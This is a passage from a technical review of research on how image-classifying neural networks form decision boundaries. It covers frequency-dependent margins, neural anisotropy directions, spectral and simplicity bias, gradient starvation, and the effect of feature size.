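In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together. One copy kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of the grid of coefficients, and the other kept only the highest-frequency quarter, the 16 by 16 coefficients at the bottom right. They then trained the network for 30 epochs on the low-pass copy alone and for another 30 on both copies.

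| Stage | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| After training on both | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| After 30 epochs on low-pass images only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| After 30 more epochs on both | 86.10% | 59.11% |

Even the finest quarter of the grid supports an accuracy of 57%, compared with 10% for guessing. After training without the high-pass images, accuracy on them fell to chance, and the margins of low-pass test images became very large at high frequencies. The nearby boundaries had not reduced accuracy on low-pass images, so fitting the data did not require removing them. The boundaries returned when the high-pass images did. *Hold me tight!* relates this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new, and concludes that a boundary lasts only while the training data support it.

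Weight decay may again be part of the reason. If the extra training used the paper's usual batch size, momentum (a running average of past steps) and weight decay, a weight that the loss never changes would shrink to about a quarter of its size over 30 epochs. In a linear classifier, this would make the margin along the forgotten directions about four times as long. The network may also have either relearned the high frequencies from scratch or recovered something left in its weights. Comparing how fast it learned them with how fast a new network does would help show which.

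### Whether boundaries need informative features

These results fit the claim that networks create boundaries only where the data contain discriminative features, but filtering is not a clean test of that claim. Filtering removes all high-frequency variation, whether or not it is related to the label, so a network might become invariant because the label information is gone or because nothing varies there any more. Swapping high frequencies between randomly chosen images would separate these explanations, because it would keep the variation but break its link to the label. The synthetic dataset with one informative direction already has this design, and the network trained on it was approximately, but not exactly, invariant to the noise.

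The converse claim, that networks are sensitive wherever the data are informative, fails on MNIST. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency 14 by 14 coefficients from each image, and ResNet-18 still reached 98.71% accuracy on the resulting high-pass digits. A LeNet trained on the same high-pass digits reached 98.65% and also classified 96.35% of unaltered digits correctly.

Networks trained on normal digits have large but finite margins along these high frequencies. A network exactly invariant to them would assign every high-pass digit to the same class, because these images differ only in their high frequencies, and its accuracy would be about 10%. The normally trained LeNet reached 44.09%, so it must respond to some of these frequencies, at least for images this far from its training data. The normally trained ResNet-18 reached only 15.73%. How much a network uses redundant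 information therefore seems to depend on its architecture, or at least to vary between networks.

Conference reviewers raised several objections to the causal claim. One considered the evidence tenuous and the synthetic data too simple to rule out other causes in real images. The swap addresses much of this because it changes the data but keeps the architecture and training method the same. After Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues responded, the reviewer was mostly satisfied about causation but still had some concerns about confounding factors.

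The same reviewer asked whether the measured margins might be an artefact of DeepFool. If DeepFool worked badly at high frequencies, margins there would have stayed large after the swap, and they didn't. But it might work worse in directions that a network barely uses, and those directions change with the training data. Only a comparison with other search methods in the same subspaces could rule this out. Another reviewer objected that the experiments on real images used only DCT directions. This objection is important because the architecture may affect which directions a network uses in ways that frequency alone doesn't describe.

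### Directions that an architecture prefers

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the architecture's influence using their datasets with a single informative direction. They built one dataset for each frequency of a 32 by 32 greyscale image, using the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT. Each convolutional architecture did well on some frequencies and badly on others, and the pattern varied between architectures. Even with little noise, the networks took much longer to fit some frequencies than others.

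Removing the pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, eliminated most of the differences in accuracy. The simplest kind of pooling replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. This halves the number of values, so a wave that repeats every 8 pixels and a faster one that repeats every 8/3 pixels both become waves that repeat every 4 values, and no later layer can separate them. Averaging keeps 85% of the slow wave's power (its squared size) but only 15% of the fast wave's. If the two waves start equally strong and only one carries the label information, the other becomes noise on top of it. The signal then has 5.8 times the power of the noise if the information is in the slow wave, but only 0.17 times if it is in the fast wave.

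Convolutional layers before the pooling could avoid this by amplifying the informative wave and filtering out the other, but training may find such a filter slowly. In an idealised linear model, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that the speed depends on

ζ = ε²m² / (σ²m²_max),

where ε is the size of the signal, σ that of the noise, m the factor by which pooling scales the informative pattern, and m_max the largest such factor. The strongest noise limits how large the training steps can be, so a signal with a small ζ grows slowly. In the example, ζ is 5.8 times smaller for the fast wave. As in the race between signal and noise, the network may then fit its training set through noise before it has learned the signal.

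A network's preferred directions need not be single frequencies. To find them without any training, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did the following:

1. Draw random starting weights for the architecture.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input at a fixed point.
3. Repeat this many times and average the outer products ∇f ∇fᵀ.
4. Rank the eigenvectors of the average by their eigenvalues.

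The ranked eigenvectors are called neural anisotropy directions, or NADs. Their matrix resembles the AGOP, but it averages over untrained networks at one input, while the AGOP averages over many inputs to one trained network. For a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, the NAD matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, so the architecture has no preferred direction. This agrees with the argument about rotated inputs. A fully connected network with three hidden layers also classified new examples perfectly, whichever direction the signal lay in.

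For convolutional networks, accuracy fell steadily as the signal moved to lower-ranked neural anisotropy directions (NADs). The decline was steepest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do better than the older architectures on ImageNet. The ranking did not simply run from low to high frequencies, and the leading NADs of ResNet-18 each combined many separate frequencies. With enough training examples, ResNet-18 learned the signal in every direction tested, so its bias affects how much data it needs.

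Two tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that these preferences also matter for real images. In one, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added an artificial clue to every training image by replacing its content along two consecutive NADs with ±0.05 in each colour channel. The six signs have 64 possible combinations, enough to encode the ten classes. The clue alone separated the training set perfectly, but it was absent from the test images. ResNet-18 relied on the clue when it lay along the top NADs, and classified the test images very badly. When the clue lay along the lowest-ranked NADs, the network learned the ordinary image features and classified the test images well. The clue was the same size in both cases, so its direction determined whether the network used it.

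The other test reversed the order of the coefficients in the NAD basis, just as the frequency swap reversed them in the DCT basis. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images was much lower, whereas the frequency swap had lowered accuracy by only one or two points on CIFAR-10. Both operations preserve all distances between images, so the difference must come from how well each arrangement suits the architecture. Exchanging low and high frequencies disturbs these networks much less than exchanging the directions their architecture most and least favors, so the small effect of the frequency swap isn't evidence that architecture matters little.

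*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extended this work to a task with a curved boundary. The two classes form concentric circles in a plane, and every other direction contains noise. Fully connected networks learned the task in any plane, but ResNet-18 seldom did when the plane was chosen at random. If only one axis of the plane was among ResNet-18's preferred directions, the network missed the other axis and fitted noise instead.

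To explain this, Movahedi and colleagues analysed how the average matrix of input gradients changes at the start of training. The change follows the variation in the data, projected onto the directions to which the untrained network already responds. Under their geometric invariance hypothesis, the same holds for the rest of training, so a network's sensitivity can change only within a subspace set by its architecture. This may be too strict, since ResNet-18 learned a linear signal in every direction when it had enough data. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) adapts the idea of preferred directions to networks that generate images.

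### Spectral bias is about a different frequency

Researchers also use "frequency" for how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. Spectral bias is networks' tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. According to *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (2024), Rahaman and colleagues coined the term, and others have since applied it to other biases, such as those that follow from a kernel's eigenvalues.

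A function can have a low frequency even if it responds to a high image frequency, and vice versa. If v is a checkerboard pattern, the function v·x responds only to the highest image frequency, but it is linear, so it changes at a constant rate. If u is a uniform brightness pattern, sin(100 u·x) responds only to the lowest image frequency but oscillates rapidly as the image gets brighter.

Spectral bias alone can't explain why MNIST and ImageNet networks have small margins at low image frequencies. The swap only rotates the input space, so any function of the normal images has a counterpart on the swapped images that varies exactly as fast. A preference for slowly varying functions would therefore make the margins follow the data in the swap experiment, as they mostly did, but it wouldn't favour either low or high image frequencies.

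In natural images, learning from high image frequencies may still often require a more complicated function. Moving a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, so v·x changes sign. To recognise a fine texture wherever it appears, a network has to respond to the pattern's strength and not its sign, which takes a nonlinear function such as |v·x|. A broad pattern hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so a linear function of it is less affected.

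### Measurements on CLIP models

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) relies on this connection to measure how simple a network's function is using image frequencies. The paper studies three CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Two process images with convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The third uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes each patch's representation from all of them.

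The experiment used pairs of images from different classes and divided the frequency range into three bands: low (up to 25% of the maximum), middle, and high (above 80%). One band was gradually changed from the first image towards the second while the others stayed fixed. Sensitivity is the total change in a class's logit along the way, divided by the distance between the two images within that band. It differs from a directional margin because it is measured between real images rather than by searching for the nearest boundary, and because a logit can change without changing the decision. The table gives the results after further training on CIFAR-10.

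| Image network | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

The transformer has the strongest preference for low frequencies. Its ratio is twice that of ResNet-50, but ResNet-50's ratio is 2.8 times that of ResNet-101, so the two convolutional networks differ more from each other than the transformer does from ResNet-50. A comparison of one transformer and two convolutional networks can't show that transformers in general prefer low frequencies. Before further training, the ratios on CIFAR-10 were 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for ResNet-101, and the training moved them in opposite directions. The high-frequency figure for ResNet-101 may be unreliable, since Chang and colleagues suspect numerical instability in a similar measurement on the same model.

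A network can be sensitive to a band that contributes little to its accuracy. Before further training, ResNet-50 classified 62.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from the low band alone. Adding the middle band raised this by 6.9 points and the high band by only 1.4, although the network was most sensitive to the high band. A likely reason is that sensitivity is measured per unit of change, and real images differ little at high frequencies. A small deliberate change at those frequencies could still have a large effect on the output.

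Chang and colleagues also changed the frequency preference directly by replacing the ReLU in the ResNets with smoother functions before further training. In ResNet-50, the smoothest version reduced high-frequency sensitivity from 2.06 to 1.33 and left low-frequency sensitivity almost unchanged, at 3.22. A slightly less smooth version gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.69% compared with 96.01% for the ordinary ReLU. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, much less smoothing gave the best average results. Chang and colleagues suggest these larger, more intricate images require more sensitivity to fine detail.

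## A simple and a complex feature that both predict the label

Networks trained on MNIST make little use of high frequencies, although these are enough to identify the digits. One possible explanation is that training favors simpler features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using datasets in which each of several features is enough to predict the label, but some need more complex boundaries than others. The networks they trained used only the simplest feature. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

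### Linear features and slabs

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible from that feature alone. When the feature is a single number, each piece is a threshold. Their linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold at zero separates the classes. In a k-slab feature, the classes alternate across k intervals, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. A 3-slab feature has negative examples in the middle and positive examples on both sides. In both the linear and slab features, neighbouring intervals are 0.2 apart.

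Their main dataset has 50,000 examples with one linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features, all independent of each other once the label is fixed. A random rotation mixes the features, so no input coordinate contains just one of them. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

An image version stacks an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 picture into one image. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. The digit corresponds to the linear feature, and the picture corresponds to the slabs. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the pictures alone.

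### Shuffling a feature across examples

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value in another, randomly drawn example. This keeps the feature's distribution the same but breaks its link to the label. Performance then falls to chance if the network depends entirely on the feature, and doesn't change if the network ignores it.

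The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

| Simplest feature | Other features | Networks | AUC, simplest feature shuffled | AUC, all others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
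| 5-slab | 7-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digit | CIFAR-10 picture | Four convolutional networks | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the complex features barely changed even the distribution of scores, so the networks were about as confident when 49 features contradicted the linear one. When Shah and colleagues gave a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden neurons one linear feature and 249 slab features, it still used only the linear one. The result was the same with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp (a related optimiser), with four activation functions, with dropout and weight decay, and with starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

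These networks are a much stronger counterexample than the MNIST networks to the idea that classifiers are sensitive to every informative direction. But shuffling tests only typical changes. In the dataset with one informative direction, random noise almost never changed the deep network's decision, but a deliberately chosen noise vector could. Shah and colleagues provide some evidence against a similar hidden sensitivity to the slabs. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that flips the decision on many inputs, and 99.6% of the one they found lay along the linear feature. A perturbation chosen separately for each input would be a stricter test.

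The image results are also harder to interpret than the synthetic ones. Nobody counted the linear pieces needed to separate the digits or the pictures. A zero and a one are easy to tell apart, but they also differ in many bright pixels. The networks might have relied on the digits partly because of that large difference, since a feature's size also affects whether a network learns it.

### A wider margin than the networks found

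A boundary that used all the features would have been much farther from the data. In the 50-feature dataset, any two examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every feature, so the distance between them is at least 0.2 × √50, or 1.41. A boundary halfway between the classes would be at least 0.71 from every example. A boundary that uses only the linear feature is at most about 0.1 from the nearest examples. Ignoring the slabs therefore reduces the smallest margin by a factor of √50, or about 7. With 250 features, the factor is about 16.

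This doesn't contradict the theorems that gradient descent maximises the margin. The theorem for logistic regression covers only linear classifiers, which can't use slabs, and the one for homogeneous networks concerns the margin relative to parameter length, not distance in input space.

A small example shows how much a slab costs in parameter length. Take two positive inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and one negative input, (−1, 0). The first coordinate is a linear feature and the second is a 3-slab. A network with one hidden layer can classify these inputs from either coordinate:

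- linear: ½ max(0, x₁ + 1) − ½ max(0, 1 − x₁), which equals x₁ between −1 and 1
- slab: 2 max(0, x₂) + 2 max(0, −x₂) − max(0, 1), which equals 2|x₂| − 1

Both networks give every input a score of exactly 1, where a positive score means a correct prediction. A hidden neuron with output weight a and incoming weights (including its bias) of length ℓ adds at least 2|a|ℓ to the squared parameter length. The total is therefore 2.8 for the linear network and 10 for the slab network. These are the smallest totals possible using each coordinate alone, and using both can't bring the total below 2.8, so minimising parameter length selects a network that ignores the slab.

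Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this result. Under the conditions below and some further technical ones, if one feature is linearly separable and training converges, the limiting network depends only on that feature, however many others there are. The features must be independent given the label, with bounded densities and ranges. The linearly separable feature's values must extend up to −γ for negative examples and start at γ for positive ones, where γ is at least 1. Every other feature's possible values must include 0 for negative examples and both −1 and 1 for positive ones. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and learns by gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss, with initial weights that let the hidden neurons change substantially.

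For data of this kind, maximising the margin therefore produces extreme simplicity bias, when "margin" means the score for a given parameter length. The theorem doesn't cover Shah and colleagues' main dataset, because its linear feature is too small relative to the slabs to meet the condition on γ.

### What happens in the first few steps

A limit reached only after infinite training can't explain which feature a network uses when training stops early. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about the start of training for data like those in the small example. The linear coordinate equals the label y. The slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and randomly −1 or 1 for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are standard Gaussian noise.

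The network is f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), with k hidden neurons. The output weights vⱼ are fixed at ±1/√k, and training changes only the incoming weights wⱼ, which start very small. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The number of examples is at least of order d², and each step uses a fresh batch. The step size η is large enough that training takes only about 4/η steps, a number that doesn't grow with d.

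The hinge loss makes the calculation easier because every example with a score below 1 has the same weight in the gradient. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight:

1. On the linear coordinate, every example that activates the neuron pushes its weight in the same direction, because the label cancels the sign of the coordinate. About half the examples activate the neuron, so the weight grows by about ηvⱼ/2 per step.
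2. On the slab coordinate, positive examples at 1 push the weight up and positive examples at −1 push it down. The neuron is active on nearly equal numbers of each, so the pushes almost cancel.
3. After about 4/η steps, the linear weight has reached 2vⱼ. Every example then has a score close to 1, the loss is close to zero, and there is little left to learn.

With high probability, the linear weights end near 2/√k in size, while the slab weights stay at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d). The linear weights are therefore larger by a factor of at least order √d, and the test error is tiny.

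The theorem explains why a network is slow to start learning a slab feature, but its assumptions differ greatly from the experimental conditions. It covers one linear and one slab feature, hinge loss instead of cross-entropy, and only a few training steps. The explicit constants in the proof also require more than 10³⁰⁰ dimensions, while the experiments used 50. The theorem is best read as describing a mechanism, which the experiments suggest also operates at ordinary sizes.

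### Gradient starvation

The slow start doesn't explain why the slabs fail to catch up later. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. In a two-class network, as in logistic regression, an example with score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to p = 1/(1 + e^s). Starvation then happens as follows:

1. At the start, all the scores are near 0, so p is about 0.5 and every feature receives a strong signal.
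2. One feature grows faster than the others and raises the scores of the examples that contain it.
3. Once an example's score reaches 5, its p is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller than at the start.
4. This factor multiplies the example's contribution to every feature, including those the network hasn't learned yet, so they barely grow.

Suppose every example contains two features, which contribute a and b to the score, and a grows ten times as fast as b. When the score reaches 5, a is 4.55 and b is only 0.45. b reaches 1 only when the score reaches 11, where p, the probability assigned to the wrong label, is about 0.00002. With small steps, this takes about 2,000 times as many steps as it would if the second feature were alone. The second feature is equally informative in both cases, but it grows more slowly alongside the first because the first quickly lowers the loss on every example.

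The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studied features that differ in how often they appear. In its model, one feature is present in every example of a class and the other in only some. The more common feature slows the learning of the less common one.

Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined starvation for networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in the weights. They collect the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights in a matrix, with one row per training example, and multiply each row by that example's label. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, which serve as the features, each with a strength s_j. The network's response to feature j is z_j. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing s₁² lowers z₂ at the end of training.

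They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the network trains on two classes with cross-entropy and weight decay. The features must be weakly coupled, meaning each example contains mainly one feature and a little of the other. The proof approximates the training dynamics near their end point. These "features" are directions in weight space, so matching them to something like a slab or a digit takes further work. Morwani and colleagues also note that the conditions are hard to interpret.

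Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the crescents were shifted apart to leave a gap of 0.1, the network learned an almost straight boundary through the gap, very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam didn't restore the curved boundary.

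Spectral decoupling, the proposed remedy, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the scores, (λ/2)s² for each example. An example then stops changing the weights when p, the probability the network gives to the wrong label, equals λs. With λ = 0.1, this happens at a score of about 1.6, and above that the example changes the weights in the direction that lowers its score. A boundary through the narrow gap gives low scores to points near it and high scores to points far from it, so both groups keep changing the weights until the network also uses the vertical direction. In the experiment, this produced a curved boundary with a larger margin. But if a single feature can give every example the score at which it stops changing the weights, the penalty does little to make the network learn another feature.

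Gradient starvation and the cancellation in Shah and colleagues' theorem are different mechanisms. During the steps the theorem covers, every example keeps its full weight in the gradient, so no feature is starved. The slab weights stay small only because the gradient contributions to them cancel. Starvation begins later, once the linear feature has raised all the scores. Shah and colleagues generally stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a score of about 4.6. Their experiments therefore show which features a network has learned by the time starvation is severe, but not what extremely long training would do.

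### When the simple feature is less accurate

If the simplest feature determines the label, a network that ignores the others loses no accuracy on similar data. To test whether ignoring them ever reduces accuracy, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature unreliable. In 10% of examples they drew its value at random between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label, so a network using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, which still determined the label perfectly.

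Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each of six fully connected networks and kept the best. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and fell to chance when they shuffled the linear feature. The same networks reached about 100% when trained without the linear feature, so adding a simple but less accurate feature made them less accurate. They acknowledge that the search doesn't prove that no version of gradient descent would use the slabs.

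Gradient starvation can't fully explain this result. The linear feature doesn't help with the random 10% of the training set, so those examples should keep producing large gradients and changing the weights. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks did fit most of those examples, but what they learned from them didn't generalise. A plausible reason is that only about 4,000 of the 40,000 examples were left for learning the slabs, and the networks could memorise those examples sooner than they could learn the pattern, as in the race between signal and noise.

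Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, didn't help on data of this kind. With a linear feature that was only 75% accurate, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member used the same feature and made the same mistakes. On a dataset made up entirely of 5-slabs, different networks learned different slabs. Each network was only about 75% accurate because the training set was small, but ensembles of ten were about 20 points more accurate. Ensembles therefore help when the data has several equally simple features, so that different members can learn different ones.

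Adversarial training should in principle favour the complex features, because they allow a larger margin. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with 20 features, ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps and ten 7-slabs with wide ones. A boundary based only on the 5-slabs could have a margin of up to 0.30, and one based on all the features could reach about 0.62. Networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer withstood every perturbation of length up to 0.25, using only the 5-slabs. With perturbations of 0.30 or more, they would have needed the 7-slabs, but training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%. Adversarial training therefore didn't overcome the bias towards simple features here, although the immediate cause was that the networks failed to learn anything.

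Shah and colleagues also used adversarial training on the images with digits and pictures, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from almost zero to at least 98%, but they report that the networks still ignored the pictures. (Their table gives accuracies of about 50% after shuffling the pictures, which would mean the networks relied on them, so the column probably refers to shuffling the digits.) A network can therefore become much more robust without using any new feature, by making better use of the one it already has.

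### Counting directions instead of pieces

Shah and colleagues' definition of simplicity requires a list of features. Morwani and colleagues proposed one that doesn't. A network has low-dimensional simplicity bias if there is a small subspace of the input space that meets two conditions:

- Replacing everything outside the subspace with the values from another example hardly changes the network's output.
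- A new network trained only on what lies outside the subspace still reaches high accuracy.

They tested this on the output of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which describes each image with 2,048 numbers. They trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on these descriptions, and it was 93.1% accurate on two classes from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. They then kept each description's component along a single direction and took the rest from another image's description. The small network's prediction matched the label of the image that supplied the single direction 89.9% of the time, and the label of the other image 49.5% of the time. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds, keeping three directions gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% originally. The network's scores changed by 25% to 29%, so the invariance was only approximate.

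This extends the evidence beyond datasets built to contain an easy feature. The first condition is weak, because every two-class linear classifier depends on a single direction, whatever the data contain. The second condition is therefore essential, because it shows that the network ignored useful information. The inputs were features from another network, so the experiment provides little evidence about which pixel patterns deep networks ignore.

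The two definitions don't always agree. A network that used only one 7-slab feature would depend on a single direction and so count as simple for Morwani and colleagues, although its boundary would need six pieces. Chang and colleagues used a third measure, the frequency ratio, on CLIP models. By that measure, a stronger simplicity bias went with better performance on data that differed from the training set, but less robustness to adversarial perturbations computed directly on the model. Shah and colleagues had suggested that extreme simplicity bias causes both kinds of failure. The CLIP results support this only for adversarial perturbations, but they don't refute the claim about data that differs from the training set, because they rest on a different definition of simplicity.

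Morwani and colleagues also trained a second network after removing the directions that the first one used. On the two Imagenette classes, the two networks didn't share 21% of their mistakes, compared with 4% for two networks trained independently. Averaging the two networks' scores also improved accuracy on noisy inputs. So the features that the first network didn't use were still learnable.

### Whether the preference comes from training

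The cancellation of pushes and gradient starvation both happen during training, but some of the preference for simple functions exists before training begins. Chang and colleagues attribute simplicity bias mainly to the architecture, especially the activation function, and say that gradient descent can reinforce it. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) summarizes evidence from three other studies. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights already compute simple functions because of activation functions such as ReLU. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the functions networks are most likely to learn tend to have compact descriptions. Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradients and obtained test accuracies comparable to those of stochastic gradient descent.

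If this is right, part of simplicity bias comes from the architecture's inductive bias rather than the optimiser's implicit bias. That would help explain why Shah and colleagues got the same result with three optimisers. But the simple function an untrained network computes has nothing to do with the labels, so its simplicity doesn't by itself determine which of two informative features training will select.

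In one experiment, Shah and colleagues separated the effect of the starting weights from the effect of training. They took a network that already classified perfectly using 7-slabs and mixed its weights with random ones in different proportions. They then put a linear feature in place of a slab the network didn't use, and continued training. When half or less of the mixture came from the slab network, the trained network used only the linear feature. Even with no random weights mixed in, the network began to use the linear feature alongside the slabs. Training therefore moves networks towards the simple feature even when they start with a complex one that works. The starting weights still matter, because the network continued to rely partly on the slabs when its starting weights were close enough to those of the slab network.

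### Blocking the simple feature

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the images with digits and pictures using spectral dynamics, the study of how the singular values and directions of weight matrices change during training. After ordinary training, a four-layer fully connected network again misclassified nearly all images when the digit was swapped for one from the other class, while swapping the picture changed almost nothing. Training with Muon, which strengthens the weaker directions in each gradient step, didn't make the network use the pictures either.

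Yunis then trained networks in rounds. After each round, he recorded the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. The next network started from new random weights, and at every training step he removed the components of its gradients and weights along the recorded directions. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were clearly digit detectors. Later networks relied on finer and finer details of the digits and eventually on the pictures, until swapping the picture caused errors on more than 60% of images.

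This result shows that simplicity bias can be overcome without removing the digits from the images or telling the network which feature is simple. It doesn't show that ordinary networks use the pictures. Errors on new images also increased in later rounds, as the networks lost access to the most reliable information. The method needs to treat the weights as matrices, because removing the recorded directions from a single vector of all the gradients had almost no effect.

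A network's hidden layers may contain information that its output ignores. To check this, Yunis trained linear classifiers to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. The classifiers reached 65.1% accuracy with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the early networks' middle layers contain some information about the picture that their decisions don't depend on. The improvement from early to late rounds is less certain, because the late result has a reported spread of 3.9 points.

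Yunis found that the method didn't carry over to larger image classifiers. When he used a linear classifier on the ensembles' features for a related task, it scored 30.4% with ensembles trained in rounds and 29.8% with ordinary ensembles. The networks in both kinds of ensemble had similar internal representations. Blocking a direction in a large network's weights doesn't necessarily block the feature it represents, and Yunis suspects that later networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

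## How feature size and the amount of data decide which feature is learned

Shah and colleagues found that networks use only the simplest feature, but all the features in their synthetic data were about the same size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues varied the size of the simple feature and found that a network almost ignores it if it is small enough.

### A small linear feature and a large alternating one

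Their dataset has 10,000 inputs with 100 coordinates each. The first coordinate is εy, where y is the label (−1 or +1), so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The second coordinate takes twelve values, and the classes alternate along it. Positive examples lie at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and negative examples at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. The other 98 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A random rotation then mixes all 100 coordinates.

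Either feature alone determines the label. Separating the classes takes one threshold on the linear feature and eleven on the alternating one, so the linear feature is much simpler by Shah and colleagues' definition. But its margin is much smaller, because a boundary that uses only the linear feature is at most ε from the nearest examples, while boundaries halfway between the alternating groups are 5 from the nearest examples.

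Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the same deep network as for their dataset with one informative direction. They trained it separately on versions of the new dataset with different values of ε and measured the median margin along each feature. When ε was below 0.2, the network separated the classes with the alternating feature and was almost invariant to the linear one. When ε was above 0.5, it did the reverse, and the change between the two was abrupt. The network classified all new inputs correctly in every case, and different random seeds gave the same result.

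Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 moves each training input by only 0.3, while the noise in a typical input has a length of about 10. This shift replaces eleven boundaries with one and shrinks the available margin from 5 to 0.5, without noticeably changing test accuracy.

### Whether training prefers connected regions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to put all the training examples of a class in one connected region, joined by straight lines where possible. A straight line between the positive groups at 0 and 20 comes within 2ε of the negative group at 10, measured along the linear feature, and the boundary has to fit through that gap. A flat boundary can tilt towards the alternating direction by about a quarter of a degree before it misclassifies some examples if ε is 0.2, and by about half a degree if ε is 0.5. On this view, the network switches to the linear feature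 once a flat boundary becomes easy enough to find.

The experiment supports the conjecture but doesn't establish it. A flat boundary exists for every ε above zero, but the conjecture doesn't explain why finding one should become easy between 0.2 and 0.5. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say it is unclear whether other biases could cause the same abrupt change. When ε was below 0.5, a small weight decay stopped the network from learning anything instead of helping it find the flat boundary, and training accuracy stayed at 50%.

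Noise could also explain the switch. Suppose a linear classifier sees only the linear feature and the 98 noise coordinates, and takes one gradient step from zero weights on N examples. Its accuracy on new inputs is about

Φ(ε² √(N/98)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With N = 10,000, this is 66% for ε = 0.2 and 99% for ε = 0.5, so the linear feature emerges from the noise in roughly the range where the network switches. (The match is looser if the classes actually lie at ±ε/2, as the margins measured on the dataset with one informative direction suggested. The accuracy at ε = 0.5 is then 74%.) Repeating the experiment with less noise or more examples would help separate the two explanations. If noise is responsible, the switch should happen at a smaller ε, although the positions of the classes along the two features would be the same.

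### Why this doesn't contradict simplicity bias

The table compares this dataset with Shah and colleagues' main one.

| | Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between classes, linear feature | 2ε | 0.2 |
| Gap between classes, complex feature | 10 | 0.2 |
| Thresholds needed for the complex feature | 11 | 4 |
| Noise coordinates | 98 | None |
| Hidden layers (fully connected networks) | 10 | 1 or 2 |
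| Training examples | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The results are compatible if the features' relative size matters. At ε = 0.5, the gap along the alternating feature is ten times the gap along the linear one, and the network still switches to the linear feature. In Shah and colleagues' data the gaps are equal, which favours the linear feature even more. The network clearly relies more on the alternating feature only when its gap is more than about 25 times as large (ε below 0.2). So networks use the feature that needs the fewest thresholds over a wide range of relative sizes, but not always.

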